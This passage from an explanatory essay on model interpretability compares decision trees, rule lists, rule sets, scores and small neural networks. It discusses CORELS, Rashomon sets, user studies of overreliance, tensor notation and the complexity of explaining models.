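As a tree, the same function looks like this:

```
A?
 ├─ yes ── B?
 │          ├─ yes ── approve
 │          └─ no ─── C?
 │                     ├─ yes ── D?
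 │                     │          ├─ yes ── approve
 │                     │          └─ no ─── reject
 │                     └─ no ─── reject
 └─ no ─── C?
            ├─ yes ── D?
            │          ├─ yes ── approve
            │          └─ no ─── reject
            └─ no ─── reject
```

The tree has seven leaves and tests C and D in two places. No smaller tree computes this function. If A fails, testing C and D takes three leaves. If A holds, the tree also has to test B, so that branch needs four leaves in total. The tree has seven leaves whichever condition it tests first.

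The repetition grows quickly. With ten pairs of conditions, the list has ten rules and a default, while any equivalent tree has at least 1,024 leaves labeled "reject". There are 1,024 ways to miss exactly one condition in every pair, and each needs its own leaf.

The rearrest list gains nothing from this. A tree that first tests whether the person has more than three prior offences needs only five tests and six leaves. Nothing repeats, because the age brackets don't overlap.

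### A rule depends on the rules above it

The saving comes at a cost to the reader. A rule applies only to people whom no earlier rule has caught, so if p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the conditions of the first three rules, the third rule really covers the people for whom

(not p₁) and (not p₂) and p₃

The role of order is easy to overlook in the rearrest list because all three rules predict rearrest. They would give the same predictions in any order, so they could be written as an unordered set of reasons.

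The order of the rules matters when their predictions differ. Aïvodji and colleagues give a rule list that predicts whether a person's salary is high or low. It predicts "high" for people with large capital gains, then "low" for the remaining single people. Next, it predicts "high" for private-sector employees with a bachelor's degree, and then for anyone with a master's or a doctorate. A single person with a doctorate but no large capital gains therefore gets "low", though someone who read only the rule about higher degrees would expect "high". Moving that rule up two places would change the prediction to "high".

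*Learning Decision Lists Using Homogeneous Rules* (Segal and Etzioni, 1994) describes the same difficulty in training. Many programs learn a list one rule at a time, but the list's accuracy depends on how the rules overlap, so nobody can judge a rule until the others are in place.

Even when the order of the rules makes no difference to the predictions, it affects any statistics printed beside each rule. Suppose a court's copy of the rearrest list gave, next to each rule, the rearrest rate of the people whose prediction came from that rule. The figure for "more than three prior offences" would leave out men aged 18 to 20, because the first rule already covers them. A reader could easily mistake it for the rearrest rate of everyone with more than three prior offences.

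The default can be the hardest line to explain, since it applies only when every rule above it has failed. With the bank's ten pairs, fully explaining a rejection means naming one failed condition from each pair, or ten facts in all. The rearrest list is short enough to avoid this problem. It predicts "no" for anyone over 22 with at most three prior offences. Angelino and colleagues treat ten rules as a rough upper limit for a readable list.

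### Many lists fit almost equally well

In seven of the ten runs, CORELS found essentially the three rules above. In the other three, it added a rule that predicts rearrest for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three prior offences. The prediction for a 24-year-old with two prior offences therefore depended on which tenth of the records Angelino and colleagues set aside for testing.

They also repeated the ten runs with only age and prior offences as inputs. All ten gave the same list, which predicts rearrest for people with more than three prior offences and for people under 25 with two or three. Its accuracy was again comparable to that of COMPAS. But it predicts no rearrest for a man of 19 with no prior offences, whereas the three-rule list predicts that he will be rearrested.

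Near-best lists form a Rashomon set, as near-best trees do. If L(h) is the error of model h and h* is a best model, the set for a tolerance ε is

{h : L(h) ≤ L(h*) + ε}

The term "Rashomon set" goes back to the statistician Leo Breiman, who wrote in 2001 of a "Rashomon effect", named after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. In *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists*, Mata, Kanamori and Arimura (2022) changed CORELS to output every rule list in the set and ran it on the COMPAS data, allowing each list two rules and a default prediction. Their reference list, produced by CORELS, was wrong about 34.8% of the training cases. Among the lists with an error rate at most one percentage point higher, one gave a different prediction from the reference list for 11% of people. For 29% of people, at least one of these lists gave a different prediction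 from the reference list.

Their headline count of 23,354 good lists is less impressive because it includes every list up to 15 points worse than the reference list, and always predicting "no" is only ten points worse.

Mata and colleagues also print a list that predicts correctly for 60.9% of people. It predicts rearrest for men with juvenile offences and for anyone aged 18 to 20 with no prior offences, and no rearrest for everybody else. It therefore predicts rearrest for a 19-year-old woman with no prior offences, but not for the same woman with three. This list is about four percentage points less accurate than the best one, but it is just as short and clear as the better lists, so a reader couldn't tell from its clarity that it is a poor theory of crime.

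So a rule list fully explains its own predictions but is a much weaker guide to patterns in the data. The rule about men aged 18 to 20, for example, is weak evidence about young men, because a comparably accurate list omits it. The rule about more than three prior offences has better support because it appears in the three-rule list, the four-rule list and the list without sex as an input. Comparing near-best lists seems to be a better way to learn about the data than studying only the best one.

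The variety also lets people choose among lists. Aïvodji and colleagues built a version of CORELS that accepts a new best list only if it keeps some measure of unequal treatment below a limit. One such measure is the gap between two groups in how often they get a "yes". Mata and colleagues found that a smaller gap can require accepting more error. Among lists within one point of the reference list's error, the smallest gap between racial groups was about 10 percentage points, and it fell to 2 only when they accepted lists with up to seven points more error than the reference list.

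### Inputs that already mean something

All these lists use inputs that people already understand, such as age and prior offences. Angelino and colleagues say they did not design CORELS for raw images or other data whose features aren't interpretable. A rule list over pixels would be no more informative than the pixel tree. For images, they suggest training a separate classifier for each part of the picture and using CORELS to combine the results. A person could then read a rule such as "if it has wheels and a windscreen, predict car". But if the wheel classifier is a neural network, the rule doesn't show how the network recognises a wheel.

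## One classifier shown to readers in several forms

The trees and rule lists so far came from different data and compute different functions, so comparing them can't show which form is easier to read. A fairer comparison keeps the function fixed and changes only the form. Suppose a clinic refers patients who have at least two of three symptoms, A, B and C. The most literal way to write this down is a table with a row for every combination:

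| A | B | C | Refer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | yes |
| yes | yes | no | yes |
| yes | no | yes | yes |
| yes | no | no | no |
| no | yes | yes | yes |
| no | yes | no | no |
| no | no | yes | no |
| no | no | no | no |

A *rule set* is a collection of rules in no particular order, and the answer is "yes" if any of them applies:

```
refer if A and B
refer if A and C
refer if B and C
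```

Logicians call this disjunctive normal form, or DNF, because it joins several "and" conditions by "or". A *score* gives points for each input and compares the total with a threshold. If each letter stands for 1 when the patient has the symptom and 0 otherwise, the clinic refers when

A + B + C ≥ 2

As a decision tree, the function has six leaves:

```
A?
 ├─ yes ── B?
 │          ├─ yes ── refer
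 │          └─ no ─── C?
 │                     ├─ yes ── refer
 │                     └─ no ─── don't refer
 └─ no ─── B?
            ├─ yes ── C?
            │          ├─ yes ── refer
            │          └─ no ─── don't refer
            └─ no ─── don't refer
```

A rule list could repeat the three rules above and add a default, but it can also make use of its order:

```
if A and B, refer
else if neither A nor B, don't refer
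else if C, refer
else don't refer
```

A patient who reaches the third rule has exactly one of A and B, so C settles the matter.

For a patient with A and C but not B, every form gives the answer "refer", but the reader takes different steps to reach it. In the table they find the third row, and in the rule set they look for a rule that fits. With the score they add 1 + 0 + 1. In the tree they answer three questions, and in the list they reject two rules before the third one applies.

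### The shortest form depends on the function

With three symptoms, all five forms fit on a page. If the clinic instead checks ten symptoms and refers patients who have at least five, the score is still one line, but the rule set needs 252 rules, one for each way to choose five symptoms out of ten. None can be dropped, because a patient with exactly the five symptoms in one rule meets no other rule.

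The tree is even larger. Each path can end after five symptoms or six absences, which gives 252 leaves for five symptoms and 210 for six absences, or 462 in all. No order of questions makes the tree smaller. Much of its size comes from repetition, because branches of a tree can't rejoin. If they could, thirty questions would be enough, because the next step depends only on how many symptoms (0 to 4) and how many absences (0 to 5) have been found so far.

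Other functions are better suited to a rule set. A bank that approves applicants who meet conditions A and B, or C and D, needs two rules, but no score that adds points for each condition can reproduce this policy. Suppose the conditions are worth a, b, c and d points, and the approval threshold is t. An applicant who meets only A and B must reach t, and so must one who meets only C and D, so a + b + c + d is at least 2t. But an applicant who meets only A and C must fall short of t, as must one who meets only B and D, so the same sum must be less than 2t, which is a contradiction.

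| Form | At least two of three | At least five of ten | Ten pairs of conditions, any one pair enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score over single inputs | 1 line | 1 line | impossible |
| Rule set | 3 rules | 252 rules | 10 rules |
| Decision tree | 6 leaves | 462 leaves | over 1,000 leaves |
| Full table | 8 rows | 1,024 rows | 1,048,576 rows |

So neither scores nor rule sets are the compact form in general. It depends on the function as well as on the model family.

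Which classifiers count as scores also depends on whether a score can give points for whole rules. If it can, the bank could give one point for "A and B", one for "C and D", and approve anyone with at least one point. Tull and colleagues define scoring systems in this broader way, which makes a decision tree a special case, with one rule for each leaf. In their scheme, a rule list differs from a score only in the last step, where it takes the first value that isn't zero instead of adding up the values of all the rules that apply.

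People who work with scores by hand tend to want small whole numbers. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2016) collects statements of this preference from medicine, criminal justice and finance. One medical team explains that whole-number points are less precise than the regression weights behind them but easier to add, and that clinicians can apply them from memory. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026) simplifies scoring further with checklists in which every rule is worth one point, so the clinician only has to count.

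### The same model as rules and as a score

In *What do we even know about interpretability?*, Skirzynski, Ustun and Glassman tested whether people treat a rule set and a score as interchangeable when the two are logically equivalent. In their controlled experiment, people made decisions with the help of the same model, shown either as a DNF rule set or as a score. People relied more on the model when they saw the score, and they also made more serious errors with it.

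The experimenters then gave the score non-integer weights, which made it look more complicated. People now behaved much as they did with the rules. For the clinic, a change of this kind could look like

1.1A + 0.9B + 1.2C ≥ 1.9

which refers exactly the same patients as A + B + C ≥ 2 but is more trouble to add up. The result makes it unlikely that the difference came simply from adding points as opposed to checking conditions, since people still had to add with the awkward weights. A plausible reading is that round numbers make a score look simple and people then accept its answer with less thought. The experiment doesn't establish that, but it does show that two forms can be equally exact and still lead to different decisions.

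A companion workshop paper, *On Interpretability and Overreliance* (Skirzynski, Glassman and Ustun, 2024), compared an interpretable model with a black box, a model whose workings the user can't see. It found that interpretable models can lead to overreliance, which is following a model further than the available information justifies. The amount of overreliance varied between models that most researchers would call equally interpretable.

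Overreliance is hard to measure. If someone agrees with a model, they might have reached the same answer alone, which is why Skirzynski and colleagues controlled for people's prior beliefs. And if participants never learn how often the model is right, following it nearly every time may be reasonable. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, examined 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that claimed to find biased behaviour. Only 10 gave participants enough information, in at least one condition, for a perfectly rational person to work out the right decision. The other 29 can't establish that bias caused the participants' mistakes.

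### How quickly and accurately people follow a model

Most experiments on form have tested something simpler, whether people can work out what a model will do. Huysmans and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models*, compared tables, trees and rules on a credit-scoring task. According to the review of earlier work in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), people preferred the tables and were more accurate with them. The same review cites an older experiment with games in which people preferred trees to tables, and another in which they described a model's behaviour faster and more accurately from a rule set than from a rule list. One would expect the last result if order makes a rule harder to read.

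Lage and colleagues kept the form fixed and varied its complexity. They wrote rule sets by hand about the food preferences or medical treatments of imaginary aliens, so that nobody could answer from prior knowledge. A typical rule linked conditions such as "rainy and grumpy" to a group of foods. They recruited 900 people online and analyzed the 367 who passed the practice questions and didn't take suspiciously long over an answer. Participants had to predict the model's recommendation, check a given recommendation, or work out whether changing one fact about the alien would make a difference.

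| Change to the rule set | Extra time per question, food | Extra time per question, medicine |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
| One more term in each rule's output | 1.6 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| One more repetition of each input | 0.9 seconds (not significant) | 1.9 seconds (not significant) |
| One more intermediate concept | 5.9 seconds | 6.0 seconds |
| Naming the concepts instead of writing them out each time | 7.9 seconds | 13.0 seconds |

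An intermediate concept here is a combination of inputs that recurs in the rules. In the clinic's rule set, defining D as "B or C" would let one rule, "refer if A and D", replace the first two. This saves a rule, but the reader has to look up D. Lage and colleagues expected naming such concepts to speed people up, but it slowed them down. They suggest that the definitions may have made the rules harder to scan. Names that already mean something to the reader might work better, since an earlier study they reviewed found that recognisable intermediate concepts can make a program faster to follow.

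None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told people to put accuracy first and speed second, so people probably dealt with harder rules by taking longer. This makes the experiment better evidence about effort than about mistakes. It also excludes everyone who failed the practice questions. However, people were less accurate when asked how a change in the input would affect the recommendation than when asked to predict the recommendation, and they took 9 to 21 seconds longer on average.

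In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) ran a larger comparison of forms. They trained neural networks to classify wines and mushrooms from six attributes and approximated each network with both a small decision tree and a linear model with one weight per attribute. They asked 340 people to predict the network's output. Some people saw the tree, some the weights and some a mixture, and in some trials they had to work from memory.

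For mushrooms, where guessing would give 50% accuracy, people who could see the tree were right 78.7% of the time, against 65.6% for people who could see the weights. When the tree was out of sight, accuracy fell to 63.9%. For wine, accuracy fell from 74.8% with the tree in view to 63.9% from memory, while people who had learned the weights were right 72.3% of the time from memory. So the better form depended on the data and on whether people could still see it. The trees had only two or three levels, but their questions contained numerical thresholds, which are easy to mix up. In a preliminary study, one student remembered a threshold as 0.56 when it was 0.72.

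Rawshan and colleagues also asked people to change one attribute so that the network's output would flip. On the wine data, people succeeded in 43.6% of trials with the weights and 26.8% with the tree. On the mushroom data, the form made no significant difference.

This tree and these weights didn't compute the same function, unlike the two forms in the experiment by Skirzynski and colleagues. Each agreed with the network on 90% of the cases shown, but they could disagree with it on different cases. The mushroom data was also less linear than the wine data, and its tree was slightly smaller. Part of one form's advantage over the other may therefore come from what it described rather than from the form itself. Earlier comparisons of rules and weights also conflict, and Rawshan and colleagues conclude from them that neither form is always better.

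Their preliminary study, in which 24 students thought aloud as they worked, gives a better idea of how people read a model in practice. Some of the students who saw the weights did the multiplication and addition roughly, leaving out the small terms. Others did no arithmetic, but remembered which weights were positive and which were negative, and judged from whether each attribute was high or low. A linear model with six weights is simulatable, but many readers apparently won't do the arithmetic.

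### Catching a model's mistakes

Predicting what a model will do is useful mainly if it helps people decide when to trust it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model that used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Some people could see the model's weights and others could not. Everyone saw the same apartments with the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour must have come from the presentation.

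In the first experiment, 1,250 people looked at twelve apartments, guessed what a model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. As expected, people who could see the two-feature model's weights were best at guessing its predictions. But they followed it no more closely than other people followed the eight-feature model with hidden weights. On ordinary apartments, following it more closely would have helped, because the model was more accurate than their adjusted estimates. People who saw all eight weights were the worst at guessing the predictions, worse even than people who saw none.

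The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, whatever the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was far too high. Surprisingly, people who could see this weight corrected the prediction less than people who saw no weights. A second experiment with 750 people and prices closer to the national average gave the same result.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two explanations. The weights might distract people from the apartment's odd features, or people who had just guessed the model's high prediction might stay close to that number. In the third experiment, people wrote down their own estimates before they knew there would be a model, and the disadvantage of visible weights disappeared. The fourth experiment dropped the step in which people guessed the model's prediction, and the disadvantage came back, so that step can't have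 been the whole cause. The disadvantage disappeared again for people who saw a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, which fits the first explanation.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested members of the public on a single kind of model, and they caution that trees, rule lists or expert users might give other results. But expertise does not reliably prevent mistakes. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues gave 119 machine-learning practitioners a task about a dataset and a model in *Interpretability Gone Bad*. Those with access to interpretability tools spent a fifth as much time on it as those without, and were 17% less accurate.

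Ease of reading can also help. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) found that people overrelied less on an AI system when its explanations were highlights than when they were written out in sentences, which were harder to take in. This seems to contradict the experiment with rules and scores, where the form that looked simpler led to more reliance and more serious errors. Both results may hold if the effect depends on what the reader can check. An explanation that makes the answer easy to test should expose mistakes, whereas a score only makes it easy to work out what the model's answer is. A clinician who correctly adds up A + B + C knows that the model will refer the patient, but the sum doesn't show whether two symptoms are a good reason to refer anybody.

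In the apartment study, visible weights did help the experimenters find the model's mistakes. They could see that the model put a high price on every bathroom, and they used this to choose apartments that the model would misprice. They point out that this would have been harder with a black box. Participants with the two-feature model could see the same weight, but they were asked to price an apartment, not to look for cases where the model would fail.

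## A two-unit network written as matrices, graph and tensors

Exclusive or is the function that gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. The light with two switches follows this function. No score over the two inputs can compute it, for the same reason that no score could reproduce the bank's policy of accepting either of two pairs of conditions. A neural network can do it with two ReLU units:

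h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

The example comes from *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of the textbook by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville. These are its values for the four possible inputs:

| x₁ | x₂ | x₁ + x₂ | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

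The first unit adds up the inputs. The second stays at 0 until the sum passes 1, and the output subtracts it twice, which brings the last row back to 0. This arithmetic takes a minute, so any remaining difficulty in reading the network isn't due to its size.

### Matrices

In the shorthand for layers, the network is h = ReLU(Wx + b) followed by y = v · h, with

```
W = | 1  1 |     b = |  0 |     v = |  1 |
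    | 1  1 |         | -1 |         | -2 |
```

This form suits computers, which can stack the four inputs as rows of one matrix and multiply them all by W in a single operation. The same two lines of algebra would describe a network with a thousand units. Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues (2026) note in *Tensor Methods for Language Models* that the computations of large language models also reduce largely to multiplying batches of matrices, an operation that programmers have heavily optimised.

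The matrix form is less good at showing how the network is put together. Both rows of W are the same, so both units respond to the same sum, but a reader has to compare the entries to notice this and would probably miss it if W had a thousand rows.

### A computational graph

A computational graph has a node for each computed quantity and an edge wherever one quantity feeds another. For this network, it can look like this:

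```
x1 ─┐                 ┌─ h1 = ReLU(s) ─────┐
    ├─ s = x1 + x2 ───┤                    ├─ y = h1 - 2*h2
x2 ─┘                 └─ h2 = ReLU(s - 1) ─┘
```

The graph makes the shared sum s obvious. The inputs affect the output only through s, so the output can depend only on how many inputs are 1, not which ones. The graph also makes it easy to examine what a connection contributes. If the edge from h₂ to y is cut, the output becomes h₁, and only the answer for (1, 1) changes, from 0 to 2.

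A graph that showed only the nodes and arrows would not specify what the network computes. If the last step were h₁ − h₂, the arrows would be the same, but the network would compute "at least one input is 1". Barbiero (2026), in *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures*, criticizes the flowcharts that usually accompany papers on neural networks because they give an overview without specifying the operations. He finds the opposite fault in equations, which specify everything but give no overview. A reader may have to work through every index of a long sum to discover that a model treats each input separately.

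### Tensor diagrams

A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of indices. A vector has one index and a matrix has two. The physicist Roger Penrose introduced a way of drawing tensors in 1971, and *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (Taylor, 2024) applies it to neural networks. In these drawings, each tensor is a shape with one line, or leg, for each index. Joining two legs means multiplying the matching entries of the two tensors and adding up the products, which is called contraction. Any unjoined legs are the indices of the result.

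The biases need a small trick. Taylor appends a constant 1 to the input, so x′ = (x₁, x₂, 1), and widens the matrix to match. For the exclusive-or network, the rows of W′ are (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, −1). The whole network is then

```
┌─ ReLU ───────────┐
│                  │
│  x' ──j── W' ────┼──i── v
│                  │
└──────────────────┘
```

or in symbols

y = Σᵢ vᵢ ReLU(Σⱼ W′ᵢⱼ x′ⱼ)

There are no loose legs, so the result is a single number. To process many inputs at once, we give x′ a second leg that indexes the examples. That leg stays loose, so the result is a list with one output per example. Barbiero points out that such diagrams translate directly into calls to einsum, a function in the PyTorch programming library that takes the leg labels as instructions.

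The notation is most useful for rearranging products, because the contractions in a diagram without ReLU can happen in any order. The order can greatly change the number of multiplications needed. Multiplying a vector by one 1,000 × 1,000 matrix and then another takes two million multiplications, while combining the two matrices first takes a billion.

The box labelled ReLU restricts this freedom. Taylor calls it a bubble, and everything inside it must be contracted before anything outside. Ignoring the bubble and combining v with W′ first gives the row (−1, −1, 2), which stands for y = 2 − x₁ − x₂. This formula is correct for three of the four inputs but gives 2 for (0, 0). That is the only input for which either unit has a negative sum, and so the only one ReLU affects.

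In larger models, a diagram can reveal structure that is hard to find in the equations. Taylor draws GPT-2, an early language model, with one leg for the position in the text and another for the 768 numbers that the model keeps at each position. Only the attention patterns connect to the position leg, so no other part of GPT-2 can move information from one word to another.

Barbiero draws Steerling-8B, a language model with about eight billion weights, and translates the diagram into 33 lines of code. That sounds like a short description of a large model, but it describes the architecture, which engineers chose before training. The same 33 lines would fit the model when its weights were still random. Barbiero also concedes that the diagrams are exact only for operations built from multiplication and addition, that ReLU and similar steps need improvised symbols, and that complete drawings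 of large models become unwieldy. (Some networks have layers that are tensors outright and need no bubbles.)

### What h₁ and h₂ stand for

All three forms describe the same computation exactly, as would a tree with a branch for each way the two units can be on or off. None of them gives a meaning to the quantities in the middle. As long as the inputs are 0 or 1, a reader could call h₁ "how many inputs are on" and h₂ "both inputs are on". But h₁ − h₂ is 1 whenever at least one input is on, so one can also regroup the output as

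y = (h₁ − h₂) − h₂

and read it as "at least one" minus "both". Each reading is correct, and the weights don't favour either.

The names also depend on which inputs will occur, and the matrices don't contain that information. If an input could be 2, then (2, 0) would give h₂ = 1 although only one input is on, so "both" would not be a good name for h₂.

### Why training gives no readable form

A person chose the weights of this network so that the example would be easy to follow. *Deep Feedforward Networks* warns that gradient descent would not usually find such clean whole numbers. It could just as well end with

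g₁ = ReLU(0.4x₁ + 0.4x₂ − 0.4)

g₂ = ReLU(2.5x₁ + 2.5x₂)

y = −5g₁ + 0.4g₂

This is the same function with the two units swapped. Each unit's incoming weights have been rescaled, and its outgoing weight compensates for the change. Any positive factor works, including the doubling and halving in the earlier example, so each unit can be written in infinitely many ways. A layer of n units can also be ordered in n! ways, which is about 2.6 × 10³⁵ for 32 units.

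Taylor describes a broader freedom of this kind, which physicists call gauge freedom. When a leg joins two tensors, one can insert any invertible matrix and its inverse on that leg, then absorb one into each tensor. In a network without ReLU, this would allow any invertible mixture of the units in a layer. ReLU rules out most mixtures because applying them before ReLU gives a different result from applying them after it. In general, only reordering and positive rescaling of the units remain.

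These symmetries can't explain much of a network's illegibility. A set of ten rules can be written in 3,628,800 different orders, but that doesn't make it unreadable. One could also remove the freedom by convention, for instance by scaling every unit's incoming weights to the same length and sorting the units. Tarasov and colleagues treat the same two freedoms as trivial in a standard method for splitting a tensor into simple parts, and they say the results are often interpretable. The symmetries do explain why unit names can't carry over between networks. Unit 7 in one trained network has no particular relation to unit 7 in another, even if both networks compute the same function.

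Training can also find a network with different intermediate steps. This one gives the same four answers:

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

Its first unit represents "the first input but not the second", and its second unit represents "the second input but not the first". Reordering or rescaling the units cannot turn it into the original network. The two networks also give different outputs for some fractional inputs, such as (0.5, 0.5), which gives 1 in the original and 0 in this one. Both have zero error on the four examples, so which one gradient descent reaches depends largely on the random starting weights.

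A bigger obstacle is that every input usually feeds every unit. Suppose a network classifies the 28-by-28-pixel images of digits with one layer of 32 units and ten outputs. Each unit has 784 incoming weights, one per pixel, whereas the three-question pixel tree at least uses only three pixels for a given image. The first layer alone has 25,088 weights. Simulating the network by hand would take up to 25,408 multiplications per image, or about 35 hours at five seconds each, though blank pixels would let the person skip many of these. The 32 intermediate numbers would also have no names.

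Finding names is harder still if several unrelated features share a unit, as in the evidence that Sharkey and colleagues reviewed. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which a layer represents more features than it has units. Here is about the simplest possible case. Suppose a photo may show a cat (a = 1) or an invoice (b = 1), and a network stores both facts in one number without a ReLU:

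u = a − b

The next layer can recover a as ReLU(u) and b as ReLU(−u). This works unless a photo shows both a cat and an invoice, in which case u is 0 and the network loses both facts. If such photos are rare, the error is small, and the network can use the saved unit for something else. Minimising error can therefore favour the shared unit over two separate ones. The shared unit is hard to interpret because no ordinary word describes a quantity that is high for cats and low for invoices.

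Tree and rule-list programs like CORELS avoid much of this, partly because they penalise length and partly because they can only build models from questions about named inputs. Ordinary network training has no comparable restriction, and legibility would be hard to add to the training objective because nobody has a formula for it.

### How hard it is to answer questions about a model

Barceló, Monet and colleagues looked for a way to compare model families without relying on anyone's impression of readability. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), they ask how much work a computer needs to answer certain questions about a model. All inputs and outputs are yes or no. The exclusive-or network on the input (1, 0), with 1 as "yes", shows what the questions mean:

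- *Minimum change.* Can changing at most k inputs change the output? Here k = 1 is enough.
- *Smallest sufficient reason.* Are there k or fewer inputs whose values guarantee the output, whatever the others are? Here it takes both inputs, because either one alone leaves the output open.
- *Checking a reason.* Do these particular values guarantee the output? "x₁ = 1" does not.
- *Counting.* If some inputs are fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest give "yes"? With x₁ = 1 there is one, namely x₂ = 0.

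Trying all four combinations works for two inputs, but a hundred inputs have about 10³⁰ combinations, so a computer needs a shortcut. Whether a shortcut exists depends on the model family.

Barceló and colleagues compare three families of models. The first is free binary decision diagrams, which are decision trees whose branches may rejoin, provided that no question appears twice on any path. The thirty-question version of the clinic's ten-symptom check is an example. The second is perceptrons, which compare a score with a threshold. The third is multilayer perceptrons, meaning networks with ReLU units and a yes-or-no output.

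| Question | Binary decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Checking a reason | polynomial time | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Counting | polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Polynomial time" means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size, which usually makes the question manageable. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for the other entries, and most computer scientists believe none exists. If the answer to an NP-complete question is "yes", there is a proof that a computer can check quickly, such as a list of inputs to change. For a coNP-complete question, there is such a proof if the answer is "no". Σ₂ᵖ-complete questions would probably stay hard even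 for a computer that could answer any NP question instantly. #P-complete problems involve counting solutions, and researchers generally consider them harder still.

Multilayer networks are never easier than the other two families, and in most rows they are strictly harder. Barceló and colleagues prove this for minimum change by encoding a well-known hard graph problem in a network's weights, so that any quick method for answering the question would also solve the graph problem quickly. Using a finer measure of difficulty, they also prove that some questions are harder for deep networks than for shallow ones.

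Trees and scores can't be ranked, because each is easier for one of the questions. Counting is easy for a tree because its leaves don't overlap, so a computer can add up the sizes of the leaves labelled "yes". For the weather tree, this gives 12 + 6 + 6 = 24 suitable mornings. A score doesn't divide the combinations into separate groups like this, and counting those that reach its threshold is hard when the weights are uneven.

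The smallest sufficient reason is easier to find for a score than for a decision tree. Suppose a clinic refers patients when 3A + 2B + C ≥ 4, and a patient has symptoms A, B and C. To find the smallest reason for the referral, one adds symptoms in order of weight, largest first, until the total reaches 4 even if the rest are absent. A alone gives 3, and A and B give 5, so the smallest reason contains two symptoms. In a tree, the effect of one input depends on the others, so the inputs cannot be ordered by weight in this way. The problem is NP-complete even for ordinary trees.

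This is consistent with Izza and colleagues' finding that a program can strip the superfluous tests from a tree's path in under a second. Stripping only requires checking whether the remaining conditions are still a reason, which is fast for trees. The program can drop conditions one at a time until it can't drop any more, but the result may not be the shortest reason. If a bank approves anyone who meets A, or both B and C, then for an applicant who meets all three, neither condition can be dropped from "B and C", although "A" is a shorter reason.

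The results fit the common belief that trees and linear models are more readable than neural networks, and Barceló and colleagues claim no more than that. They say their measure may not be the right notion of interpretability. It describes the worst case as models grow, so it doesn't apply to the exclusive-or network, whose four inputs can be checked quickly. It also measures work relative to the size of the model, and a tree can be far larger than a network that computes the same function. Most importantly, it ignores what the inputs mean, so a tree over pixels or over columns named V1, V2 and V3 does as well as the weather tree.

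### Labels in logical models

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks names account for most of what people find readable in other kinds of model too. In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022), he considers a diagram in the style of Judea Pearl, a pioneer of causal modelling. In the diagram, the season affects whether it rains and whether the sprinkler is on, either of these can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. The mathematics doesn't use the words that make the diagram look so easy to understand. The same diagram could describe how the season affects bedroom temperature and exercise, how these affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work. With random strings in place of the words, it has the same content but looks about as opaque as a neural network.

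Wentworth thinks interpretability consists of connecting variables to the world, which he agrees isn't the diagram's job. A researcher who finds a network unit that responds to trees has to check whether it does so reliably. A node labelled "tree" in a logical model needs the same check, and the label may only make people forget to do it. He suggests that networks are safer in this respect, because nobody can mistake an unlabelled unit for one they understand.

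Some readers replied that Wentworth had merged two problems. *Tracing* a computation means following how the parts of a model produce its output, and *grounding* its variables means establishing what they stand for in the world. The distinction resembles Lipton's between simulatability and decomposability. A person can trace the small tree over columns V1, V2 and V3 without grounding its variables, but can do neither for a large network. Wentworth's argument concerns only grounding.

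A commenter on the post argues that a model that solves a problem with 5 unlabelled parameters can reasonably be called more interpretable than one that needs 5,000, but that neither is interpretable if the numbers are a trillion and a quadrillion. The commenter would have preferred a title like "logical and probabilistic systems can be giant messes too".

Wentworth's objection is also weaker for the trees and rule lists considered so far. They test only inputs, whose names come from how somebody collected the data. "More than three prior offences" gets its meaning from the offences that clerks recorded, and if the records are wrong, the error is in the data. The objection applies fully to variables that a model computes, such as h₁ and h₂, or the wheel detector in a rule list about cars. It would also apply to a logical model with millions of internal nodes that a computer had learned from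 data, since nobody would have named those nodes either.

### Pseudocode as a goal

If a network's form has no readable parts, one might try to write a readable program that does the same thing. Daniel Filan proposed this in the 2018 blog post *Mechanistic Transparency for Machine Learning*. He wanted tools that turn a trained network into something like pseudocode, an informal program for human readers, so that developers could study the algorithm without running the system.

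The pseudocode could use large steps such as "sort" or "detect cats", as long as each step had pseudocode of its own, down to pieces of the network so small that a person could work out what they do with pen and paper within an hour. Filan's two main conditions were that putting the pieces back together must give the original network, or one so close that the differences don't matter, and that the steps must make sense to people. Describing a network of 256 layers as "apply the first 128 layers, then the other 128" would meet the first condition but wouldn't help anyone understand the network.

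For the exclusive-or network with inputs of 0 or 1, the pseudocode could be a single line:

```
return 1 if the number of inputs equal to 1 is odd, else 0
```

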